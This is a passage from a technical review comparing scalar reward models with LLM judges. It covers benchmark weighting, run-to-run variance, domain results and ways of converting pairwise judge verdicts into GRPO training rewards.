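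The reply does not apply to training, where a million such verdicts would cost $62,500. *OSReward* concludes that even its frontier judges are too expensive for the millions of calls that reinforcement learning requires. The reply also does not apply when a user is waiting for the result, since paying more cannot make an hour of checking instant.

Even with a large budget, verification may not be the best way to spend it. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studies best-of-N selection for questions about videos. When voting already did about as well as any selection could, verification did not help and sometimes hurt. In other cases, the verifier was more accurate when it answered the question itself, which was also cheaper because it did not have to read the candidate solutions. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* notes that with enough training data from the right domain, a reward model can be both more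 accurate and cheaper than a prompted judge.

### Running the same test twice

A judge that samples its output can give a different verdict on a second run. If a judge were equally likely to be right or wrong on a fifth of the prompts in a 1,763-prompt test, its score would vary between runs on the same prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. Averaging several ratings reduces this variation for most prompts, which is another reason to report how many ratings each score used.

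Setting the temperature to zero may not remove the randomness in ratings. Lail and Markham still improved from 72.5% to 77.1% by averaging eight ratings at temperature zero, so the ratings must have differed. They suggest that tiny rounding differences on the provider's processors were responsible.

Hosted models can also change without notice. Lail and Markham warn that Microsoft's Azure service may silently switch the deployment behind a model. They collected their data in one run, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown. A published result should name the exact model version and the dates of the calls, and its raw outputs should be available. Others can then recompute the score from those outputs, but they cannot rerun a model that the provider has withdrawn.

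Scalar models have no sampling step, but their scores can still change with the software. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, describes how the benchmark's maintainers investigated a user's complaint. The user had run one 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same preference data three times, changing only the batch size, which is the number of texts processed together. Accuracy was 42.9% with one text at a time, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

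The maintainers found that, with one type of model, five identical copies of a text in the same batch got scores from −1.98 to −2.74. They also found that some software cut off the end of long texts, including the final marker from which the model computes its score, and that wrong chat templates added variation. Turning off truncation and putting the padding (the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long) on the left reduced the variation but did not remove it.

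Small numerical errors matter most when the chosen and rejected answers have similar scores. The model in the complaint had an average score gap of about −0.1 with the original template. A stronger model had an average gap of 2.6, but its accuracy still ranged from 76.4% to 77.6% across batch sizes of 1, 5 and 20. The maintainers consider an error of 1 to 3% unavoidable on most results.

That error is as large as many gaps between adjacent entries on a leaderboard. Scalar models take little compute to run, so an evaluator can repeat the test at several batch sizes and publish the range. With a judge, every repetition takes as much compute as the original run, so it makes sense to repeat only a random subset of prompts and use it to estimate the variation in the full score.

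## Reading published rankings domain by domain

Scalar reward models led the first RewardBench table in 2024. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a scalar model, ranked first among the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues listed, with a score of 89.0. The best prompted judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 75.4, although it had almost nine times as many parameters.

ArmoRM's 14-point lead came from trick questions (76.8 against 58.9), safety (92.2 against 69.2) and reasoning (97.3 against 78.5). The judge was slightly ahead on ordinary chat (97.6 against 96.9). ArmoRM's reasoning lead may partly reflect material it had seen in training. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination there because developers widely use the source of the maths pairs to train reward models.

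### How the average sets the order

RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally in the final score. The upper part of this table shows scores that Malik and colleagues published in 2025. The last three rows show the average recomputed in other ways. "Skywork-V2-Llama" is short for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain and number of prompts | Skywork-V2-Llama (scalar) | LMUnit, 72B (trained judge) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | Claude Opus 4 (prompted) |
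|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, 475 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following, 160 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math, 183 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety, 450 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus, 495 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties, 102 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Published average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Average without Focus | 81.3 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
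| Average without Focus and Safety | 77.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 70.8 |
| Average with equal weight per prompt | 88.7 | 86.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 |

Skywork-V2-Llama leads Gemini by 4.6 points on the published average. Excluding the Focus domain narrows the gap to 2.0 points and moves Gemini from fifth place to second. Excluding Safety as well narrows the gap to about 0.3 points, far less than the sampling error of roughly two points.

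Weighting every prompt equally has the opposite effect. The gap grows to 8.3 points because Focus and Safety contain half of the prompts. Claude also overtakes Gemini. Under the published rule, one Ties prompt has almost as much influence as five Focus prompts. LegalRewardBench, by contrast, weights every pair of answers equally, so its large categories count for more.

Gemini beats Skywork-V2-Llama only in Math. It would take the lead if Math had about 40% of the total weight and the other domains shared the rest equally. That weighting would suit someone who mostly needs to check calculations, but not someone who runs a general chatbot.

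Comparisons with newer judges depend on the type of average too. In Lail and Markham's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84.8% on the five domains other than Ties. Skywork-V2-Llama's 2025 scores on those domains average 84.7% when domains are weighted equally and 89.2% when prompts are. Claude Haiku 4.5 has therefore either caught up or remains about four points behind, depending on which average the 84.8% represents.

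### Focus and Safety

Each Focus prompt has one answer to the user's question and three answers to slightly different questions. For example, one user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. Prompted judges may lose points here because the wrong answers can be well written and accurate, but this is conjecture.

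The scalar models' high scores on Focus seem to depend a lot on their training data. Malik and colleagues trained scalar models from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on two collections of preference pairs, using the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The model trained on the Tulu collection scored 71.3 on Focus, and the one trained on Skywork's collection scored 93.7. Skywork's developers had selected their collection to produce high scores on existing benchmarks.

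A 70-billion-parameter scalar model trained on the Tulu collection scored only 63.2 on Focus, well below every judge in the table above. The table is therefore good evidence that Skywork's models do well on Focus, but weak evidence that scalar models in general do.

Skywork's data also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's Safety score, from 81.1 to 88.0. To score well on Safety, a model must agree with a particular policy on refusals. For example, refusing is the correct response to a request for instructions to build a homemade tattoo gun. A scalar model can learn such a policy from examples, while a judge without a stated policy may prefer a response that gives the instructions. This difference and the content filters that affect some judges could explain part of the scalar models' lead. Malik and colleagues left out several categories where people disagree about what a model should do,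 but the remaining ones still involve some policy choices.

### Maths, code and puzzles

Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.8 and 85.2 on Math, compared with 77.6 for the best scalar model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over that model is about three times the standard error of the difference. A plausible reason is that a generative judge can solve a problem before it assesses the answers, whereas a scalar model makes only one pass through each answer. However, Claude Opus 4 scored below two of Skywork's scalar models, so the ability to generate text does not guarantee a higher score.

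JudgeBench offers better evidence, because Tan and colleagues varied how much one model reasoned. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the same pairs with the same prompt at three levels of effort:

| Evaluator | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
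| Best scalar score in the category | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 54.8 |

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort added 20 points on reasoning puzzles and 17 on coding, but only 4 or 5 on knowledge and maths. At low effort, it matched the best scalar scores in every category except coding. JudgeBench's rule on answer order also put o3-mini at a disadvantage.

The clearest difference between families in these tables is therefore that reasoning judges lead on code and puzzles. However, the samples are small, with 98 reasoning pairs and 42 coding pairs, and the scalar models date from 2024. A newer or larger scalar model might do better.

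Four of the five scalar models scored exactly 50.0 on coding, or 21 of 42 pairs. Random guessing would get exactly 21 right only about 12% of the time, so four such results probably have a common cause. The models may have made the same mistakes after training on similar data, or a problem such as truncated programs may have affected all of them. Someone repeating the test should inspect the individual scores before concluding that scalar models can't judge code.

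Models with equal averages can also have opposite strengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B both scored 64.3 overall on JudgeBench. Claude was 18 points behind on maths and 14 ahead on coding.

The ranking also depends on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in the main JudgeBench set. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o overtook it with 53.9%. Much of this happens because the construction method selects questions that the answering model gets right only some of the time, and a judge built on that model is likely to find the same questions hard.

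### Facts and specialist knowledge

For Factuality, Malik and colleagues kept only prompts on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about the accurate answer. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3 when they later tested it as a judge on this domain. It had picked the accurate answer when asked specifically about accuracy, but often chose differently under the benchmark's general instructions. Random variation and tied ratings may account for some of the difference, but the low score probably reflects the instructions more than Claude's knowledge of the facts.

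Scalar models may benefit on Factuality from how the test was labelled. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 when trained on the Tulu collection and 62.9 when trained on Skywork's data. GPT-4o supplied the Tulu preferences and also labelled the test, so the model may have learned some of the standards GPT-4o applied there. Neither scalar models nor language-model judges have a secure lead in this domain. The two LMUnit judges scored 87.2 and 84.6, and the scalar model Skywork-V2-Llama scored 84.6.

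On LegalRewardBench, which includes 2026 models, general judges have a clearer lead. Huang and colleagues divide their Chinese legal tasks into five categories:

| Evaluator | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |

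Claude's lead over the scalar model ranges from 3 points on Analysis, which covers evidence and disputed issues, to 15 on Knowledge. GPT-5.5 is ahead of the scalar model overall but trails it by 7 points on Decision, which includes predicting sentences and judgments. That gap would matter to someone using GPT-5.5 for those predictions.

Much of the lead on Knowledge may come from greater legal knowledge rather than from judging in text. When Huang and colleagues added a reference answer to the prompt, Qwen3-14B, a much smaller general model, rose from 76.6 to 90.7 in this category, close to Claude's score without a reference. The scalar models had no reference answer, so the test does not show how much one would narrow their gap.

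The order of the scalar models also changes between benchmarks. Skywork-V2-Llama beat Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by almost 6 points on RewardBench 2 but trailed it by 7 on LegalRewardBench (70.9 against 78.1). The Qwen base model may handle Chinese better, but the published scores don't show how much of the gap comes from language and how much from legal knowledge.

### Instruction following

The precise instruction following domain in RewardBench 2 tests whether an answer meets a requirement such as avoiding the letter "u". A program checks compliance, so the labels are unusually clear. Skywork-V2-Llama scores highest at 66.3, but its 4-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is smaller than the standard error on 160 prompts. That model is also an exception among scalar models, since none of the other Skywork models in the table scores above 50.0.

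The same model does poorly on IF-RewardBench. Its correlation of 0.133 is the best that Wen and colleagues reported for a scalar model, but it means that the model ordered only about 57% of the labelled pairs correctly, ignoring ties. Gemini 3 Flash ordered about 76% correctly. By the earlier conversion for normally distributed scores, the scalar model's 66.3 on RewardBench 2 would correspond to about 83% on pairs.

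Differences between the tests may explain the contrast. IF-RewardBench includes requirements about style and social situations, which a program cannot easily check. It also includes longer conversations and system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). With system prompts, Skywork-V2-Llama's correlation was 0.039, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.489. Scalar models may have seen few such examples in training, but that is a guess.

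The results favour the strongest general models rather than generative judges as a group, so the ability to generate text does not by itself explain Gemini's lead. Qwen3-32B, a general model with reasoning, scored 0.129, about the same as the much smaller Skywork-V2-Llama. RRM-32B, the best verifier trained to reason, scored 0.072.

General models can also judge using a list of requirements. When Wen and colleagues had them check each requirement separately, DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation rose from 0.288 to 0.395 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's from 0.054 to 0.238. The researchers did not test the dedicated reward models this way. A user with a good checklist can therefore expect a general judge to do better than its score without one.

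Wen and colleagues class LMUnit as a discriminative reward model rather than a judge. Grouping it with the scalar models would give them the highest RewardBench 2 score on Factuality, and prompted judges would no longer lead on Ties.

### Both types trained on the same data

Comparisons that start from the same language model and use the same preference pairs remove the largest differences between published systems. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model and a generative judge on up to 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The judge read both answers and output "A" or "B" without reasoning. The scalar model was more accurate on 1,000 test pairs from the same collection, while the judge was more accurate on 3,000 samples from RewardBench.

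Wang and colleagues call this result preliminary. In their main experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their improved judge, GRAM, scored 11.0 points above the plain scalar model on RewardBench and 5.1 above the plain generative judge, which puts the plain judge 5.9 points ahead of the scalar model. GRAM had extra training on unlabeled answer pairs, so its 11.0-point lead over the scalar model does not isolate the difference between the two types.

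They suggest that scalar training makes overfitting easier, because the model learns a direct mapping from an answer to a score. The judge has a harder task with more varied input, which may encourage it to learn more general rules. The two training objectives are closer than this explanation implies, however. If $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the model's raw scores for the two letters and A is correct, the judge's loss is

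$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\epsilon$ is the label-smoothing parameter, the share of the target probability that training assigns to the wrong letter. With $\epsilon = 0$, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to letter scores instead of answer scores. The main other differences are that the judge reads both answers together and keeps the language model's original output layer. Its 5.9-point lead could come from either difference, so we can't conclude that a generative judge would also be better at scoring one answer at a time.

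Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on legal data. They trained the scalar models with the Bradley-Terry loss and the generative judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct preferences. These are the overall accuracies on LegalRewardBench:

| Starting model | Prompted, without training | Scalar, 6,000 pairs | Generative, 6,000 pairs | Scalar, 39,000 pairs | Generative, 39,000 pairs |
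|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 68.4 | 76.2 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 72.6 | 70.8 |

The generative judge scored higher than the scalar model when both were trained from Qwen3-8B, but lower when both were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 39,000 pairs, the two scalar models finished less than half a point apart, while the two generative judges were 8 points apart. Generative training may preserve more of the starting model's ability as a prompted judge, which would help a strong starting model and hold back a weak one.

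When training starts from Qwen2.5 with 39,000 pairs, the scalar model leads by only 1.8 points, about one standard error. The 9-point lead with 6,000 pairs is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, though another training run could give a different result. A developer choosing between the two types would learn more from a small trial with the intended starting model than from either type's best leaderboard score.

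## Turning a judge's verdicts into training rewards

A leaderboard records which answer wins, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the policy writes. A scalar reward model gives that number directly, but when a judge outputs letters, developers have to convert its verdicts into rewards. The conversion can matter as much as the judge. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy twice with the same 8-billion-parameter judge but different conversions. The policy scored 35.8% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2 with one conversion and 41.3% with the other.

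### How GRPO uses rewards

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of $m$ answers, and the evaluator gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The optimiser makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push.

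If a judge rates all four answers 9, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) A benchmark can give partial credit for a tie, but in training this group contributes nothing.

A scalar model might give the same four answers 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2. The mean is 2.05 and the standard deviation about 0.112, so the advantages are about 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 and 1.34. Scores of 21, 20, 19 and 22 would give the same advantages, because dividing by $\sigma$ removes the scale of the differences. If the four answers are equally good, the policy still gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

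A scalar model's lack of ties helps it on a leaderboard but can therefore amplify noise in training. A slight but consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, is a greater risk because GRPO magnifies it whenever the answers are otherwise equal. Some versions of GRPO omit the division by $\sigma$, which keeps small differences small but makes the size of the updates depend on the evaluator's scale.

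Coarse ratings cause a different error when they don't all tie. Suppose the underlying scores are 8.9, 8.7, 8.6 and 8.4, which round to 9, 9, 9 and 8. The third answer is slightly below average, so its advantage should be −0.28. After rounding, it is 0.58, the same as the best answer's.

### What a reward has to preserve

Wang and colleagues require that rewards rank the answers to a prompt correctly and that the gaps between rewards be proportional to the gaps in the answers' quality.

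The need for the right order follows directly from the formula, since a higher reward always means a higher advantage within the group. For the gaps, write $q_i$ for the true quality of answer $i$ and suppose that $r_i = b\,q_i + d$, with $b$ positive. The mean reward is then $b\mu_q + d$ and the standard deviation $b\sigma_q$, so

$$A_i = \frac{b\,q_i + d - (b\mu_q + d)}{b\,\sigma_q} = \frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

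These advantages are the same as those the true qualities would give. Both $b$ and $d$ cancel, even if they differ from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry score does not affect the advantages here.

An evaluator can rank every pair correctly and still fail on the gaps. Take four answers with qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and an evaluator that gives them rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4:

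| Quality | Advantage from true quality | Reward | Advantage from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 1 | −1.34 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 2 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 4 | 1.34 |

The third answer is below the group's average quality, but the optimiser makes it more likely. Pairwise accuracy on these answers is 100%, so a leaderboard cannot show the problem.

### When a judge gives nearly everything the top score

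Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* what happens when a judge's score is constant within a group. In their system, a planner writes reasoning about a problem, and a second model with fixed weights uses that reasoning to write a program or an answer. Half of the planner's reward depends on whether the result passes a check. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the second model's success rate.

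Let $p_i$ be the success rate with reasoning $i$ and $p_0$ the rate without any. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same score $c$, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(p_i - p_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,p_0$$

The last term is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)$ is positive, so it cannot change the order. The judge therefore adds no information about quality, and the policy learns only from the checks.

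This nearly happened when Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a prompted judge with a detailed rubric. The judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples. If the other 27 were spread at random, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only top scores. The planner trained with this judge averaged 51.5% on four coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for one trained on the checks alone and 54.9% for one trained with a scalar reward model for reasoning.

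The result fits the lemma, but it is a poor test of scalar reward models against language-model judges in general. Han and colleagues had trained the scalar model on groups of good and deliberately flawed reasoning about the same problem, and telling these apart is close to what it had to do in GRPO. The judge was a small general model with no such training.

### Rating each answer

A judge that rates each answer separately can supply rewards with one call per answer. *IRPM* (2026) takes this approach because the naive way to convert pairwise verdicts into rewards is to compare every pair of answers, and the comparisons grow with the square of the number of answers. It trains the judge on pairwise data. For each pair, it samples several judgements of the chosen answer and several of the rejected one, then compares the two sets to compute the judge's training reward.

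Ratings can't rank answers that receive the same grade. Such ties are harder to avoid in reinforcement learning because all the answers in a group come from one policy and often differ little in quality. Averaged or expected ratings break most of these ties, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it scales up the small differences whether they reflect quality or noise.

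### Comparing each answer with one reference

A pairwise judge needs a second answer to compare with each sample. One common choice is a reference that the current policy writes by taking the most probable token at every step. The reward is the probability of the letter that stands for the sample. In GRAM, their earlier generative judge, Wang and colleagues average this over both orders:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{A} \mid \text{sample first}) + P(\text{B} \mid \text{sample second})\right]$$

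If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 0.7. Such a reward can preserve the order of answers but compresses the gaps between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers that are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points better than the reference beat it with probabilities of 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, so each additional point adds less than the one before (0.15, 0.07 and 0.03). Taking the logarithm of the odds would restore equal steps if the probabilities were accurate.

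Written reasoning makes accurate probabilities less likely. Once an analysis has concluded that answer A is better, the final letter is almost certain, however close the comparison was. Wang and colleagues measured this in a model that reasons about one answer and then outputs a label. The probability of the positive label was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, which left only 11.7% in between. (They did not publish the same figures for a pairwise judge, but the cause would be the same.)

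When a group contains both wins and losses, these rewards form two clusters with almost no useful distinctions within either. When every sample beats the reference, the rewards might range from 0.991 to 0.999, and GRPO scales those tiny differences up to full-sized advantages. This can be worse than an exact tie, which gives every sample zero advantage.

GRAM avoids the collapse by outputting a letter without reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tried this in *RRC*, but it made little difference. The policy's AlpacaEval2 score rose from 31.4% to 32.4% with a 3-billion-parameter judge and fell from 35.8% to 35.1% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Either the collapse does less damage than they suggest, or losing the reasoning roughly cancelled out the benefit of more varied probabilities.

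Xu and colleagues use no probabilities when they train a policy with Rubric-ARM, their rubric-based judge. The judge compares each sample with the reference in both orders and gives each verdict as a letter. A sample earns 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times.

A reward with only three possible values distinguishes coarsely between the answers in a group, but it was enough to improve the policy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.8 on instruction-following and chat measures before training, 52.3 after GRPO with RM-R1 as the judge, and 55.4 after GRPO with Rubric-ARM. Coarse rewards may work here partly because the reference improves along with the policy, so samples keep winning some comparisons and losing others.

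### Counting wins within the group

The sampled answers can also serve as one another's opponents. The judge compares every pair in the group, and each answer's reward is its number of wins multiplied by a constant $\alpha$:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[\,o_i \succ o_j\,]$$

Here $o_i$ is a sampled answer, and the bracket is 1 if the judge prefers $o_i$ to $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. The bracket depends only on the judge's final letter, so it does no harm if reasoning pushes that letter's probability close to 1.

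Wang and colleagues argue that win counts satisfy both requirements, since a much better answer should beat more competitors, but win counts meet the requirement about gaps only weakly. If the judge's verdicts contain no cycles or ties, the eight answers in a group always get 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 wins. Their advantages then run from −1.53 to 1.53 in equal steps of 0.44, whether the answers are nearly identical or very different. Like the scalar model, win counting therefore tends to amplify noise, and it can't distinguish a narrow win from a large one.

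Graded comparisons avoid the second problem. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages an answer's pairwise scores over the rest of its group and shows that, with a single dimension of preference, its method reduces to GRPO with this average as the reward. To see what the average preserves, suppose that each pairwise score is the difference in quality, $q_i - q_j$. Then

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne i}(q_i - q_j) = \frac{m}{m-1}\,(q_i - \mu_q)$$

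The reward is proportional to the difference between the answer's quality and the group's average, which satisfies the second requirement. A judge that outputs only letters cannot provide these differences.

Discarding the gaps between scores can help, however, if the gaps are unreliable. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this on image-generation models. When the policy maximised scores from the reward model UnifiedReward, its images drifted towards a dark style that the reward model overrated. The researchers then used the same scores only to decide which image won each pair, and trained on win rates, which made the drift much weaker.

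A likely explanation is that win rates limit the benefit of exploiting a flaw in the reward model. With raw scores, one extreme answer in a group of eight can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but with win counts the maximum is 1.53. This evidence covers only images and one kind of drift, but it suggests that keeping rewards proportional to score gaps is desirable only when the evaluator measures those gaps well, and that scalar models might also benefit from having their scores converted to win rates.

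### Counting wins against fixed anchors

Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute in large groups, so Wang and colleagues also compare each sample with a fixed set of reference answers, which they call anchors. A policy that does not change during training generates the anchors in advance. A sample's reward is the number of anchors it beats, again multiplied by $\alpha$.

With eight anchors, a sample can have from 0 to 8 wins, and samples can tie. If all eight samples beat the same five anchors, they get equal rewards and GRPO makes no update. Anchors can therefore give nearly equal answers the same reward, which a strict ranking of the group cannot do. They also partly preserve the size of quality differences, because the gap between two rewards depends on how many anchors rank between the two answers.

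Wang and colleagues justify fixed anchors by arguing that anchors from the current policy would improve during training, so the reward for the same answer would keep falling. This matters less under GRPO than their argument implies, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any drop shared by the whole group. With fixed anchors, a policy that improves enough will beat every anchor with every sample, and the rewards will all tie at the maximum, so the anchors need to include some answers that the policy still loses to.

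More anchors gave better policies in their tests, but eight or 16 produced most of the improvement, and 256 did no better or slightly worse. They suspect that a set that large contains many near-duplicates.

### Voting and repairing cycles

To reduce random variation in a reasoning judge's verdicts, Wang and colleagues have it judge each pair of answers up to eight times and take the majority verdict. They randomize the order of the two answers.

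Eight votes can split 4–4, which happens 27% of the time when the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. The published algorithm then gives the win to the sample over the anchor or, within a group, to whichever answer comes first in the list. An odd number of votes would avoid ties. A majority vote also treats 8–0 and 5–3 the same, so using the share of votes as the reward would keep more information about the gap between the answers.

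Majority votes can still form a cycle. Suppose the judge prefers A to B by 8–0, B to C by 7–1 and C to A by 5–3. Each answer has one win, so all three get the same reward. The Kemeny rule instead picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Ranking A above B above C contradicts six votes: one for C over B and five for C over A. Every other ranking contradicts more, so A, B and C get rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

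Checking every possible ranking is impractical for large groups, so Wang and colleagues use a shortcut that accepts the most lopsided verdicts first and rejects any later verdict that would complete a cycle. Without this repair, AlpacaEval2 scores fell by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger. This modest benefit fits the earlier finding that order effects cause more contradictions than cycles do. The repair also always produces a strict ranking, so it removes any ties that correctly reflected equal quality.

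### How much the conversion improved training

The *RRC* experiments compare these conversions with a scalar reward model. Wang and colleagues trained both types of evaluator on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 human comparisons, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the policy, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 examples, then ran GRPO on 7,500 with eight samples per prompt and, for the anchor method, eight anchors.

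The following results are for the 8-billion-parameter evaluators and a policy that reasons before it answers. The evaluators saw only the final answers.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy before GRPO) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge, token probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
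| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Judge, wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Judge, wins against anchors, eight votes | **41.3** | **59.8** | 56.9 | **48.6** |

Wang and colleagues conclude that generative judges are better at ranking than at scoring. In a preliminary comparison of 3-billion-parameter models, their judge was well ahead of the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that lead disappeared when they used the judge's token probabilities as training rewards. Using win counts as rewards instead appears to restore the lead.

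The comparison between the two families is not fully controlled. Both models had the same binary labels, which is why Wang and colleagues call the setup controlled and fair, but only the generative model also trained on HelpSteer3's written explanations of the preferences. Its 8.1-point lead over the scalar model on AlpacaEval2 therefore combines the effects of the explanations, the model type and the conversion.

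The scalar model's scores were also never converted into wins. This would have needed no extra judge calls within a group and only one score for each anchor. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to generative judges rather than available with any evaluator.

Rows that share a judge are better evidence about the conversion, because the explanations affected all of them equally. Without voting, switching from token probability to anchors added 3.6 points on AlpacaEval2. The anchor method made eight times as many calls, so Wang and colleagues also gave the token-probability method extra calls. With the smaller judge, the token-probability method then scored 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 35.8% for anchors and 36.4% for wins within the group.

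Extra calls alone therefore don't explain the gain. But the strengthened baseline seems to have asked repeatedly about a single reference, while the other methods used seven or eight different opponents. Averaging the token probabilities against all eight anchors would show whether it helps more to vary the opponents or to discard the probabilities. The 30.1% is also lower than the 31.4% from a single call. Averaging should not normally make a reward worse, so results may vary by at least a point or so between training runs.

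A further weakness of AlpacaEval2 is that a language model decides whether the policy's answer beats one from GPT-4. In this study, GPT-5 was the final evaluator, and GPT-4o helped choose which checkpoint to test. A policy trained on a language-model judge's verdicts may pick up habits that other language models score highly. The protocol corrects for length but not for other aspects of style.

MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux have known correct answers, so shared taste can't inflate their scores. On MATH-500, the policy trained with anchors and voting scored 6.6 points above the one trained with the scalar model, which is about twice the standard error for 500 problems. On MMLU-Redux it led by 4.2 points, but only 1.5 of those were a gain over the policy before GRPO. The rest came from the scalar reward lowering the other policy's score. The improvement is therefore probably real, though AlpacaEval2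 may exaggerate it.

The methods ranked similarly in other settings. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a reasoning policy and 3-billion-parameter evaluators, the AlpacaEval2 scores were 27.8% for the scalar model, 30.9% for token probability and 35.8% for anchors with eight votes. When the Llama policy answered without reasoning, the scores with the larger evaluators were 30.1%, 32.3% and 34.8%, respectively. Voting did not help the anchor method in that setting, where the score with a single vote was 35.2%.

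### Calls per training group

With $m$ samples, comparing all pairs takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls, and comparing each sample with $n$ anchors takes $mn$. The next table gives the number of calls for a group of eight samples, not counting the work of writing the reference or the anchors.

| Reward | Calls for 8 samples | Calls with 8 votes | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 8 (no generated text) | Not applicable | Almost continuous |
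| Rating from 1 to 10 | 8 | 64 | 10 values, or more if averaged |
| Token probability against one reference, one order | 8 | 64 | Continuous, but mostly near 0 or 1 after reasoning |
| Letters against one reference, both orders | 16 | 128 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 224 | 0 to 7 wins |
| Wins against 8 anchors | 64 | 512 | 0 to 8 wins |

Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient method, but in their main setup, using anchors takes more than twice as many calls as comparing all pairs. With $m$ samples, using $n$ anchors saves calls only if $n$ is below $(m-1)/2$, which allows at most three anchors for eight samples. With eight anchors, the two methods take the same number of calls at 17 samples, and anchors take fewer in larger groups. With 64 samples, comparing all pairs would take 2,016 calls and using eight anchors would take 512.

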